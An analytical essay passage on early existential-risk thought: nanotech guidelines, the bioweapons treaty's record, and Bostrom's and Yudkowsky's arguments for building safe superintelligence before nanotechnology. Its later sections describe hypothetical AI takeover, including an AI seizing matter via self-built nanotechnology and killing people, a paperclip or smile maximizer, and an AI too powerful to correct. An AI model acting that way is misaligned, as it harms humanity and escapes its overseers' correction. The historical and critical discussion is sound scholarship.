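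The industry may lose little by following these rules. A later draft of the *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) cited work by Drexler and Chris Phoenix which found that manufacturing does not require free-living replicators. Specialised machines fixed in place could make the same products, and a machine removed from such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb taken out of its socket. If this is right, the industry could give up the most dangerous design and keep nearly all the benefits.

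The guidelines were voluntary. Their drafters pointed to the American rules on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. Privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review under those rules even though they didn't have to. This is good evidence that a profession can prevent careless accidents, but little evidence about how people who intend harm would behave. Jacobstein acknowledged that terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, build replicators that survive in the wild.

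The drafters did not endorse any treaty, although they said there were reasonable arguments on both sides. They reasoned that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. Whether that is worse than no ban depends on who those people are. In the earlier arithmetic, a ban that stopped 99.99% of a million people at random would leave a hundred and cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 63% to about 0.01%. The ban would work much less well if the people who evaded it were the ones most likely to do harm, as More feared. Those people would also ignore the guidelines. More accepted this and concluded that open societies had to develop the technology faster to defend themselves.

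Some writers still wanted a treaty. In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, Howard (2002) called for an "inner space" agreement modelled on the 1967 treaty that bans weapons of mass destruction from outer space. According to a note below the summary in schnippy's Foresight Institute post of the same title, Howard also drafted a "plan B" that would outlaw all nanoscale research and development. Such a ban would cover ordinary work on materials and electronics as well as replicators, so it comes close to the broad relinquishment that Kurzweil thought impossible.

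### The record of the biological weapons treaty

The United States unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969 after a policy review under President Nixon. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Non-aligned countries had asked for strict verification during the negotiations, but Cold War tensions prevented it, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members spent years trying to add a verification system, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected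 the draft, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty while massively expanding its biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls this programme by far the largest and most sophisticated any country has undertaken, and says it lasted at least until the 1990s. When the American and British governments confronted Moscow in 1990, organisations involved in the programme wrote the official reply, which one of the programme's senior scientists later called a lie from beginning to end. Iraq also violated the treaty.

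This record weakens Joy's precedent. The Soviet Union broke the ban for about two decades, and its programme employed many scientists whose professional ethics did not stop it. Small groups might be even harder to catch, since they would not need such large facilities. But the record does not show that every ban must fail, because nobody tried this one with inspectors. Inspections would have been difficult, since the treaty defines a biological weapon partly by its purpose, and malicious intent is hard to prove. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, attributes the lack of verification to this difficulty. The chemical weapons treaty does have verification provisions.

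The United States also showed restraint, giving up its biological weapons before any treaty required it to. NTI credits the convention with helping to deter countries from acquiring such weapons for more than thirty years, though that effect is hard to measure because nobody knows which countries would have built them without the treaty. Even the Foresight Guidelines, which endorse no treaty for nanotechnology, suggest that moral disgust might have limited biological weapons, although they are fairly easy to make.

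The convention also required much less than Joy proposed. It bans biological weapons but lets scientists study dangerous germs to develop vaccines and treatments. That makes it a better precedent for Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than for limits on knowledge. Jacobstein made a similar point about nanotechnology, which he considered closer to the chemical industry than to chemical weapons. Giving up AI would be a bigger sacrifice than giving up anthrax bombs, because a government would lose AI's other possible benefits as well as a weapon.

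### How the essay divided its readers

Joy told Salon that he had sent the essay to a few hundred senior people at Sun and received about 25 replies, all supportive. Opinion was less favourable on the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky had set out his race against nanotechnology. One subscriber called the essay well written and expected it to be "a watershed event". Another, in *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us*, predicted that many on the list would disagree with Joy's view that people could and should prevent the end of humanity. Someone replied that the end of "humanity as we know it" was different from extinction, since many transhumanists hoped to become something other than human.

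Joy later moved toward his critics' position. By 2006 his venture-capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, including new antivirals, faster diagnosis and better vaccines. He still wanted to restrict some information, but he now proposed making companies insure against catastrophe, which would make the most dangerous products too expensive to sell. In 2000 he had told Markoff that survival was possible but "not a given", and he now said he did not believe people would become extinct in the twenty-first century.

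Joy wanted people not to build superintelligent machines. Some readers who shared his fear of them disagreed. More thought nobody could prevent AI, and recommended preparing defences against rogue machines while people gradually merged with the technology. Bostrom also expected a ban to fail, and wanted superintelligence early. Yudkowsky, who later argued that relinquishment works only if everybody agrees to it, came to believe that somebody had to build a benevolent AI before anyone built a hostile one. He and his backers founded the Singularity Institute about four months after Joy's essay appeared.

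## The case for superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom feared replicators as much as Joy did, but he recommended a different response. He posted the first presentable version of his paper on existential risks in May 2001, about a year after Joy's essay appeared. In the version published in 2002, he advised people to influence the order in which technologies arrive and to develop superintelligence early.

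### The period of vulnerability

Bostrom's argument depends on the period of vulnerability between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. To show how dangerous this period might be, he imagined that a leading laboratory had just built the first general assembler. In this scenario, people had already worked out designs for dangerous replicators and posted them on the Internet, and other laboratories would soon have an assembler too because most of the research behind it was in the open literature. He thought the technology would then reach rogue states, hate groups and perhaps eventually "lone psychopaths", and that sooner or later one of them would release a replicator.

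Bostrom proposed temporary controls for this emergency. Governments would agree to limit the use of assemblers, without necessarily banning them, and would monitor compliance closely. Countries that refused to join would face persuasion, then pressure, and finally force. He argued that a government developing assemblers without adequate regulation would be committing aggression even if it had attacked nobody, because this would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He wanted any attack on such a country to be no larger than necessary, and suggested compensating its people.

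Such controls would only have to hold until the defences were ready, so the total risk depends heavily on how long that takes. If the chance of a fatal breach were 2% each year, the total risk would be about 33% over twenty years and about 4% over two. Shortening the wait from twenty years to two would therefore remove most of the danger, even if the controls themselves got no better.

### Changing the order instead of imposing a ban

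Bostrom objected that prohibiting some technologies would work only if nobody broke the ban. An imperfectly enforced ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may be good enough, because a little smuggling does little damage. But with replicators that can survive in the wild, "even a single breach could be terminal". Laws in most countries would therefore not protect anyone if a few less scrupulous countries went ahead. The others could not count on paying them to stop, because treaty negotiations might fail even when every country would gain from a deal.

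Bostrom thought people could influence how fast technologies develop, and potentially the order in which they arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up helpful ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, for example, this would mean governments promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom considered a development that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless a responsible country made it and so increased its lead over potential enemies. This exception is problematic because nearly every government considers itself responsible.

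For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack. An active shield would itself consist of tiny machines, so nobody could deploy one before assemblers existed. The leading developers would have to build assemblers and keep them from everybody else until they had finished the shield. Bostrom's plan therefore also needs something like a ban, though only a temporary one that a few powerful countries could impose on the rest.

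Bostrom may have dismissed longer-lasting bans too quickly. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, compared an imperfect ban to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He thought public opposition had probably stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, even though they were legal. If so, a technology's commercial value depends partly on what the public will accept. An imperfect ban is not enough against replicators if a single violation is fatal, but it could give the people working on defences the extra time Bostrom wanted.

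### Why superintelligence should come early

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom made the case for early superintelligence in one paragraph, starting from the claim that people will have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what". If so, waiting only postpones the danger, and the remaining choice is which other dangers to face first.

The claim is an instance of the more general technology completion conjecture, which Bostrom published later. The conjecture holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, supports it with inventions that arrived long after somebody first imagined them. Leonardo da Vinci sketched a flying machine with a rotating screw centuries before the helicopter, and engineers had built most of Charles Babbage's mechanical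 calculator by 1991, well over a century after he designed it. These delays show that the conjecture implies little about dates. Even if superintelligence is bound to arrive eventually, it could be delayed by a hundred years, and its designers could use the time to make it safer.

Bostrom (2003) next argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence could advise on policy, because it would be better than people at predicting the results of each policy. It could also estimate how people would judge those results if they were more intelligent and had a very long time to think. Bostrom did not explain why rival governments would take the advice. But he also expected a superintelligence to develop weapons probably capable of "safely disarming a nuclear power", and whoever had such weapons could end a standoff without persuading anyone.

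The most important step in Bostrom's argument is that a superintelligence would speed up progress in nanotechnology, and so shorten the time between the arrival of dangerous replicators and the arrival of adequate defences. This could happen even if it helped attackers and defenders equally. Suppose that human researchers would need five years to design a dangerous replicator and twenty years to build defences, which would leave the world exposed for fifteen years. If both projects went ten times as fast, they would take six months and two years, and the world would be exposed for only eighteen months.

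Nielsen found this step "not obvious at all". If a superintelligence helped the attackers more than the defenders, he pointed out, it would make the situation worse. In the example above, it would have to help the attackers far more to lengthen the exposure. If it only doubled the speed of work on the shield, the shield would be ready in ten years, so the exposure would be shorter than fifteen years however quickly somebody designed the replicator. The bigger difficulty is that a shield has to work across the whole planet. People would have to test it, manufacture it and persuade governments to allow it, and faster thinking might do little to speed up these steps. In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) took seriously the objection that some of the observations science depends on take a long time to collect. He expected a superintelligence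 to remove many of today's bottlenecks but thought that new ones would appear.

The speed-up would also apply to weapons nobody has thought of yet, each of which might bring its own period of vulnerability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months, bringing great medical advances but also formidable new problems. Bostrom's argument is about getting through one known danger faster. It would be weaker if superintelligence brought forward many unknown dangers before people had learned to rely on it for defence.

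Bostrom argued that developing superintelligence first would help with the dangers of nanotechnology, while getting nanotechnology first would "do little to diminish the risks of superintelligence". Yudkowsky later built his case for Friendly AI on a similar comparison. Drexler's expectation that assemblers would build enormously faster computers strengthens the argument, because those computers could bring AI sooner without making its goals any better.

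Bostrom allowed one main exception. Some people might think it important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds instead of writing a program, perhaps because an uploaded person would start out with human values. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, which gives them a reason to want it first. That order would mean going through the period of vulnerability without a superintelligence to help.

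### The conditions Bostrom attached in 2003

The 2003 paper presents the argument as a choice between facing one danger and facing two. Building superintelligence is a gamble, but if it comes first, it may then protect people from nanotechnology and many other threats. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it and then take the same gamble. Bostrom concluded that people would minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

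He expected enormous benefits from a machine with the right goals, including an end to disease and poverty. But he thought the first superintelligence might be so powerful that nobody could stop it from carrying out its main goal. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days instead of years. People could not count on correcting a mistake afterwards, so choosing the original goal well was "of the utmost importance".

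Bostrom wanted a superintelligence's top goal to be friendliness toward at least every human being, and probably many other sentient creatures, with each getting a significant share of the benefits. He thought the exact division might matter less, because if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would provide a very long and very good life. He also recommended giving the machine an explicit goal structure with one clearly identified goal at the top. It would then have a reason to stay friendly, just as Gandhi would have a reason to refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

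A superintelligence could go wrong in several ways. Its builders might design it to serve only themselves or whoever paid for it. Well-meaning programmers might make a mistake. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Or the machine might create a world that people thought they wanted, and they would then find that something essential to a good life had been lost forever.

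A machine that reliably obeys its owners would avoid the second of these failures but not the first. Nielsen illustrated this with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried in the 1980s and 1990s to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everybody. A perfectly obedient superintelligence under the cult's control could do terrible damage. He concluded that the basic problem is how much power such a machine confers, whether on its user or on itself. Bostrom's condition that the machine serve everybody addresses this problem, but it requires the people who control the project to give up the chance to keep the machine for themselves.

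The two goals in the phrase "with great care, as soon as possible" also conflict, because care takes time. In his comparison, Bostrom treats the gamble on superintelligence as equally risky whether it comes before or after nanotechnology. But he left open how designers should define friendliness or build it into a machine. If another ten years of work would make a good outcome much more likely, hurrying to beat nanotechnology might add more risk than it removes. Bostrom did not say how to weigh care against speed. His conclusion is mainly useful as advice not to delay once the machine is safe, and in 2003 nobody knew how to make it safe.

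### Later versions of the principle

In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon applied Bostrom's principle to AI itself under the name "differential intellectual progress". They wanted work on the scientific and philosophical problems of AI safety to go faster than work on AI capabilities, so that people would develop safe superhuman AI before any other kind. This shifted the emphasis from developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, as Bostrom had urged, to putting safety research ahead of superintelligence. Someone could follow their advice by slowing AI down, which would be hard to reconcile with Bostrom's "as soon as possible".

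Other writers extended the principle to technology in general. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) took low-emission energy as their model, because governments had promoted it to reduce the harm from fossil fuels. They distinguished three kinds of protective technology, and Sandberg, a co-author, gave examples of each in his own chapter. A safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself, as electronic locks do when they prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A defensive technology, such as a seat belt, reduces the harm without changing the danger. A substitute, such as solar power, provides the same benefit with less risk. Sandberg added that the American military may have deliberately set its nuclear lock codes to all zeros, so even a good safety technology can fail if its users resent it.

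The claims for the principle became more modest as the paper was revised. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* presented the principle as one of responsible innovation that might still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. After a 2023 revision, Sandbrink and colleagues described it as one lens for generating policy options, which people should then consider more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the old name altogether.

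Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related idea called defensive acceleration in 2023. He wanted people to speed up technologies that favour defence, and preferred those that do not concentrate power in a central authority. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting, by contrast, included surveillance. Bostrom recognised that dictators could abuse it, and hoped for a two-way version in which citizens could also watch the agencies that watched them.

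Superintelligence has largely disappeared from lists of protective technologies, and Nielsen suspected that few people in 2024 would count work on it as differential technological development. He wondered whether attention explained the change more than evidence did, because around 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence, and by 2024 the reverse was true. Yet he was coming to think it at least plausible that people would need superintelligence to develop other protections, which unsettled him.

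### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

All these proposals require somebody to judge, before a technology exists, whether it will protect people more than it endangers them. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could do this, writing in a passage Nielsen quotes that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a related problem named after David Collingridge, a British historian of science. Early in a technology's development, people don't know enough about its harms to regulate it well, and conditions that increase their knowledge tend to reduce their control.

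People have often guessed wrong about the consequences of new technology. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber. Bostrom's paper gives the example of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

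Even when people understand what a technology does, they may disagree about its effects. Nielsen notes that many analysts feared President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles would make an American first strike more likely, even though a shield looks defensive, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Some people hope geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, will limit the damage from global warming, while Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own.

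Sandberg replies that foresight often fails but sometimes works. It is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Foresight is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, since people can learn from earlier versions. His clearest current example is encryption. Powerful quantum computers could break nearly all of today's codes, so researchers are already designing codes that should resist them.

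He also argued that protective projects can survive some errors of judgement. Stopping a dangerous technology may require every developer to hold back, whereas one willing funder may be enough to start work on a defence. Being able to act alone is an advantage if the funder is right about what the technology will do, but it also allows a mistaken group to build something dangerous that it believes is a defence.

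The reply works much better for new codes and vaccines than for superintelligence. Sandberg thought people could judge a protective technology most reliably when it was simple and acted directly on the problem, and least reliably when it had many indirect effects or could serve almost any purpose. Superintelligence would be the most general-purpose technology. If it emerged within days, as Bostrom thought possible, people would have little chance to learn from earlier versions. Sandberg described the argument for getting a safe superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology as "widely debated", and added that some risks might be too hard even for a superintelligence to handle.

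## Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for building Friendly AI first

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky reached a conclusion similar to Bostrom's and argued for it at much greater length. By then he no longer believed a superintelligence would be good by default. He still wanted somebody to build an AI before nanotechnology arrived, but only after learning how to make it Friendly.

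### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky thought there was nothing to lose by building a superintelligence as fast as possible. He reasoned that if some things really are right or wrong, a much smarter mind will probably discover which, and if nothing is, a world in which a machine kills everybody is no worse than any other. But a machine that discovers a moral truth need not act on it; Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, could understand ethics perfectly and still do nothing but make paperclips.

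By June 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky accepted that AI was an existential risk and that most kinds of unfriendly AI would cause sudden extinction. He also proposed safeguards, including one in which an AI counts its own improvements. If it makes more than 50,000 without a programmer watching, it stops trying to grow and calls the programmers. If it reaches 51,000 anyway, it puts itself into a kind of stasis until they arrive.

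Yudkowsky still wanted to move fast, mainly because he expected safety to add little work. He predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly, so a careful team would not fall far behind a careless one. If the team slowed the AI's growth, it should do so only briefly, or a rival might overtake it. He also thought waiting would not help, since faster computers would make an AI easier to build but not easier to make Friendly. He concluded that the best time to create Friendly AI was shortly after computers became powerful enough to run one.

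Yudkowsky thought relinquishment appealed to people who could not bear to accept any risk of extinction. Such people might reject a plan with a 20% risk of extinction in favor of one with a 5% chance of avoiding the danger altogether and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The second plan would kill everybody about 86% of the time. He made up these numbers to illustrate a mistake in reasoning and had no way of knowing whether the real choice looked like this.

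In late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that they would have killed him and everybody else. He had argued carefully that going ahead at full speed was the wisest choice available. He now saw that the wisest available choice could still be fatal, because he was not being graded "on a curve" against the other projects, just as excellent reasons for stepping somewhere do not protect a person from a landmine buried there. He decided to stop, admit that he was not ready to write code, and go no further until he knew that it was safe. This was hard to say in a field where people without a program or a company had little standing.

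Yudkowsky wrote this account six years later, and he may have remembered the change as more sudden than it was. A reader commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted a message from December 2002 in which Yudkowsky offered all his ideas about enhancing human intelligence to anyone willing to spend at least $100 million a year on them. He added that nobody took enough notice to support such projects, while computers kept improving. He had changed his mind about when it would be safe to build an AI, but he still thought somebody would have to build one.

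### Power without a motive

Yudkowsky opened the chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. Hardly anyone would knowingly press a button that would destroy the world, but he worried about people pressing it because they were sure it did something else.

Yudkowsky argued that people make this mistake easily because they imagine an AI as a sort of person. Humans all have nearly the same kind of brain, so they can predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in the other person's place. The word "AI" covers a far wider range of possible minds, and two AIs might differ more than a person differs from a petunia. It therefore makes little sense to ask what AIs in general will want, and it is more useful to ask what a particular design would do.

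Yudkowsky thought two common arguments went straight from what a powerful AI could do to what it would do. Some people reason that it could wipe out humanity, so nobody should build it, and others that it could invent medicines that save millions of lives, so somebody should. He called this mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after an imaginary person who notices that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of them. The point also explains his paper's title. If AI could only make global risks worse, he wrote, the problem would be simpler, but an AI with the right motives could reduce them.

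The designers would have to supply those motives, and Yudkowsky described two ways they could fail. In what he called a philosophical failure, they build what they intended, but it is the wrong thing. A programmer who believes that communism or libertarianism makes people happy might instruct an AI to establish that system. If the belief is false, an AI with that fixed instruction has no reason to reconsider. Yudkowsky advised programmers to specify the ends and let the AI learn how to achieve them.

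In a technical failure, a program does something its programmers did not expect. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a well-known story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It correctly sorted 100 new photographs, but at the Pentagon it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. An AI that learned to value smiling human faces could go wrong in the same way. While it was weak, it would have to please people to see them smile, and its designers would be satisfied, but once it was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles.

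Yudkowsky took the smiling faces from a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who replied that the tank story does not apply to his kind of learning system in general. Even if Hibbard is right, the example shows that Yudkowsky distrusted testing because the failure would appear only after the machine had become too powerful for anyone to correct.

### From a fast mind to control over matter

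Yudkowsky expected an AI to become this powerful by improving itself. He compared the process to the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues produced in Chicago in December 1942. They stacked layers of uranium and graphite and tracked *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* stays below one and keeps growing if *k* stays above one.

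Self-improvement might have a similar threshold. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 more on average, a single improvement sets off a series of about 1,700 before progress stops. If the figure is 1.0006, the expected number of improvements has no limit. The programmers might notice little difference in their own work as they crossed the threshold, just as Fermi's team had crossed its threshold by adding material slowly and steadily.

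The comparison with Fermi's pile shows that steady work can have a sudden result, but not that AI would behave this way. Fermi could calculate beforehand that his pile would reach the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers. Nobody has a similar calculation for software, and as an AI used up the easy improvements, each one could again lead to fewer than one further improvement on average. Yudkowsky's other evidence was also indirect. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, and this fairly small difference was enough for people to take over the planet. He admitted that he could not calculate an answer, and defended the assumption of large jumps partly as a safety margin.

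Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and Yudkowsky saw nothing in physics to prevent a mind from running a million times as fast as a human one, the same speed-up that Drexler and Vinge had imagined. Such a mind would find human hands and factories unbearably slow, so it would look for what he called rapid infrastructure, a means of changing the physical world quickly and on a large scale. His leading candidate was molecular nanotechnology, because molecular operations are very fast and machines can copy themselves from atoms, which are identical and readily available.

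Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, has commercial laboratories make proteins to its designs, and uses them as crude machinery for building better machinery. He guessed that this might take about a week, or some 19,000 years to an AI thinking that fast. The scenario assumes that long enough thought can replace most of chemists' experiments. Yudkowsky stressed that he had invented it and that a smarter mind might find a better route. He also pointed out that each added detail makes a story less likely to be true, even if it makes it more convincing.

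An AI with such tools could rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goals, without needing robot armies or blackmail. People would die unless those goals gave it a reason to spare them. The AI could kill people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Yudkowsky's hopes for a Friendly AI came from the same premises. An AI that could rearrange matter for its own purposes could also do it for people, and he expected a Friendly one to solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or by creative thinking. He thought curing cancer was too modest an example, because the underlying problem is that nobody can reprogram living cells, and a machine that could would be able to cure cancer, diabetes and obesity together.

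The predictions of catastrophe and rescue depend on the same claims about an AI's speed and power, so anyone who doubts that an AI could master nanotechnology in a week should also expect less from the rescue. But catastrophe would be easier to bring about, because many different goals would lead an AI to use up the matter that people need, while only a carefully chosen design would protect them.

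### One group, most people or everybody

Yudkowsky classified plans for reducing global risks by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, because one person or small group who refuses can cause the catastrophe. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as the voters of a country or the member states of the United Nations, and can work even if a few refuse. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, money and determination to complete a particular task.

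Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies hopeless. He thought majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but take decades of work and a good deal of luck, and look easier than they are because history books focus on the movements that won. He preferred local strategies where they were possible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than changing politics across the world.

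Yudkowsky objected to bans in general because one group can speed up a technology it likes, while slowing a dangerous one usually takes a majority and stopping it tends to require everybody. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had already complained that Joy kept writing about what "we" must relinquish, as if humanity could make decisions as a unit. He added that people who support a helpful technology do some good from the start, whereas advocates of a ban achieve nothing until they have enough political power to impose it.

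For AI itself, the kind of strategy people need depends on what AIs turn out to be able to do. Yudkowsky considered four possibilities.

| What AIs can do | What people would need |
|---|---|
| No single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a hostile minority | A majoritarian strategy: most developers build Friendly AIs |
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe, and even one Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off hostile ones | An easy local strategy: one group builds a Friendly AI, and can afford mistakes along the way |
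| The first AI to pass some threshold can settle the outcome for everyone | A difficult local strategy: one group makes that AI Friendly at the first attempt |
| A hostile AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | A unanimous strategy: everybody refrains, forever |

If it were enough for most AIs to be Friendly, ordinary politics could do much to make AI safe. Researchers would copy one another's successes. Governments could require them to publish their safety plans, or punish those whose machines did damage. Some developers would still make mistakes, but society could absorb these as it absorbs crime.

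Yudkowsky thought the first-mover effect more likely, meaning that the future depends mainly on the character of whichever mind first reaches some key level of intelligence. That level might be the point at which self-improvement becomes self-sustaining, or the point at which an AI can obtain rapid infrastructure. As an example, he said that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet humans ended up with all the technology because their ancestors reached the key level slightly earlier.

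A first-mover effect makes the task smaller in one way, because somebody has to get Friendly AI right only once and in one place. But they have to succeed on the first try, and before anybody else finishes an AI built to a lower standard.

Yudkowsky considered sharp jumps in intelligence probable but did not claim to be sure of them. He also argued for planning around them because a plan designed for a sudden jump does less harm if the jump never comes than a plan designed for slow-growing AIs does if one AI suddenly becomes far more intelligent. The planners would still have an AI design meant to stay Friendly under extreme conditions, which should also work under milder ones, and they could then try to persuade other developers to use it. This is a good argument for demanding a high standard of safety but a weaker one for neglecting politics, since a political movement that takes decades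 to build will not be ready if people start it only after discovering that progress is slow.

Yudkowsky also considered whether developers could avoid the problem by building AIs that choose never to grow beyond a fixed level of ability. He argued that this helps only if the limited AIs are strong enough to defeat unlimited ones or prevent people from building them. Otherwise, they only delay the first superintelligence. He compared the situation to dealing cards from a deck until either the ace of hearts, a Friendly superintelligence, or the ace of clubs, a hostile one, turns up. The chance of survival then depends on how common Friendly designs are compared with hostile ones. If hostile superintelligences are nine times as likely as Friendly ones, the first has a 90 percent chance of being hostile, however many limited AIs come before it.

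### Whether AI should come before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky called the choice of whether to develop AI or nanotechnology first "something of a trick question", because the answer has little to do with which is more dangerous. Like Bostrom, he asked instead whether success with one would help people deal with the other. He had made the same comparison in 2001, when he believed that AI was inherently safer than nanotechnology but noted that his argument did not depend on this.

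The argument is valid given its assumptions. If people must get through both dangers, whichever comes first, their overall chance of survival is the chance of surviving the first multiplied by the chance of then surviving the second. If Friendly AI makes nanotechnology safer, and nanotechnology does nothing to make AI safer, then AI should come first, even if it is much more dangerous.

Like Joy and Bostrom, Yudkowsky expected attack to stay ahead of defence. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. He thought a superintelligent Friendly AI could help close such gaps. In 2001 he had suggested that even an AI of roughly human ability could be useful, because it would work enthusiastically on defences against replicators and refuse to design weapons.

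Yudkowsky could not see how nanotechnology would make it easier to build a Friendly AI, and he thought it would make it easier to build an unfriendly one. He imagined a well-meaning group of governments that develops nanotechnology, prevents accidents with replicators and, with much more difficulty, sets up worldwide defences against deliberate attacks. Extremely powerful computers would be among the first products and would look like some of the safest. Someone would then use one to build an AI by brute force, without understanding it well enough to make it Friendly, and everyone would die despite these precautions.

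This story depends on his view that computing power can replace understanding. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error, without any understanding. Each improvement in hardware lets slightly less capable researchers build an AI but doesn't reduce the insight needed to make it Friendly. Yudkowsky therefore considered faster computers bad for human survival, and joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months.

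The claim that nanotechnology would not help with Friendly AI is in tension with another part of the chapter, where Yudkowsky wrote that smarter people would find Friendly AI easier to build, and that nanotechnology was the most likely means of scanning a brain in enough detail to copy and improve it. Nanotechnology could therefore help indirectly. He would probably answer that nanotechnology would provide powerful computers first, and that somebody would use them to build an AI before anyone had finished improving a human mind. This may well be true, but it is a prediction about timing, which can't be settled by asking which technology helps the other.

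Yudkowsky preferred Friendly AI to come first "all else being equal". This qualification matters because people can choose to try for a Friendly AI before nanotechnology but can't be sure of succeeding. Like Bostrom's, his comparison leaves open how to weigh care against speed. He also advised people to consider only sequences they could realistically bring about, since some technologies may be so much easier to develop than others that nobody can change which comes first.

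### Why Yudkowsky would not wait for smarter people

Vinge had thought it would be easier to improve human intelligence than to build a mind from scratch. Yudkowsky considered both routes at the start of his career and chose AI, mainly because he did not expect enhanced people to arrive in time to affect AI's development.

To explain why, he considered the extreme case of uploading a person's brain and gradually making the copy more intelligent. A faithful copy has to reproduce every biological quirk that affects thought, so the computer would need far more power than the brain. If the scan required molecular nanotechnology, as he expected, people could probably also build a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains combined. Researchers would already have spent years studying detailed pictures of working neural circuits. Someone with that hardware and knowledge could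 build an AI before anyone finished upgrading the copy.

The upgrade would be difficult too. The brain did not evolve to be modified, and a small change in its chemistry can bring on schizophrenia, so an enhanced person might not stay sane. Yudkowsky compared the project to enlarging a living bird, step by step and without killing it, until it is as big and fast as a Boeing 747, and he thought building the 747 would be easier.

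Yudkowsky thought milder methods of enhancing human intelligence would not give the world any ability it lacks. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 would be an achievement, but humanity already has people that intelligent, and it would be simpler to find one and ask for help. To make a difference, an enhanced person would have to be smarter than anyone alive. Yudkowsky warned that such a person would also be dangerous, since someone clever enough to save the world might be clever enough to build a hostile AI. He also feared that regulators would forbid the experiments and that even an enhanced genius would need years to learn the subject.

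Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against human enhancement by copying brains into computers, because the hardware this requires could also be used for AI. It is weaker against biological methods, which do not need enormous computers. His main objection to those was his fear that they would be too slow.

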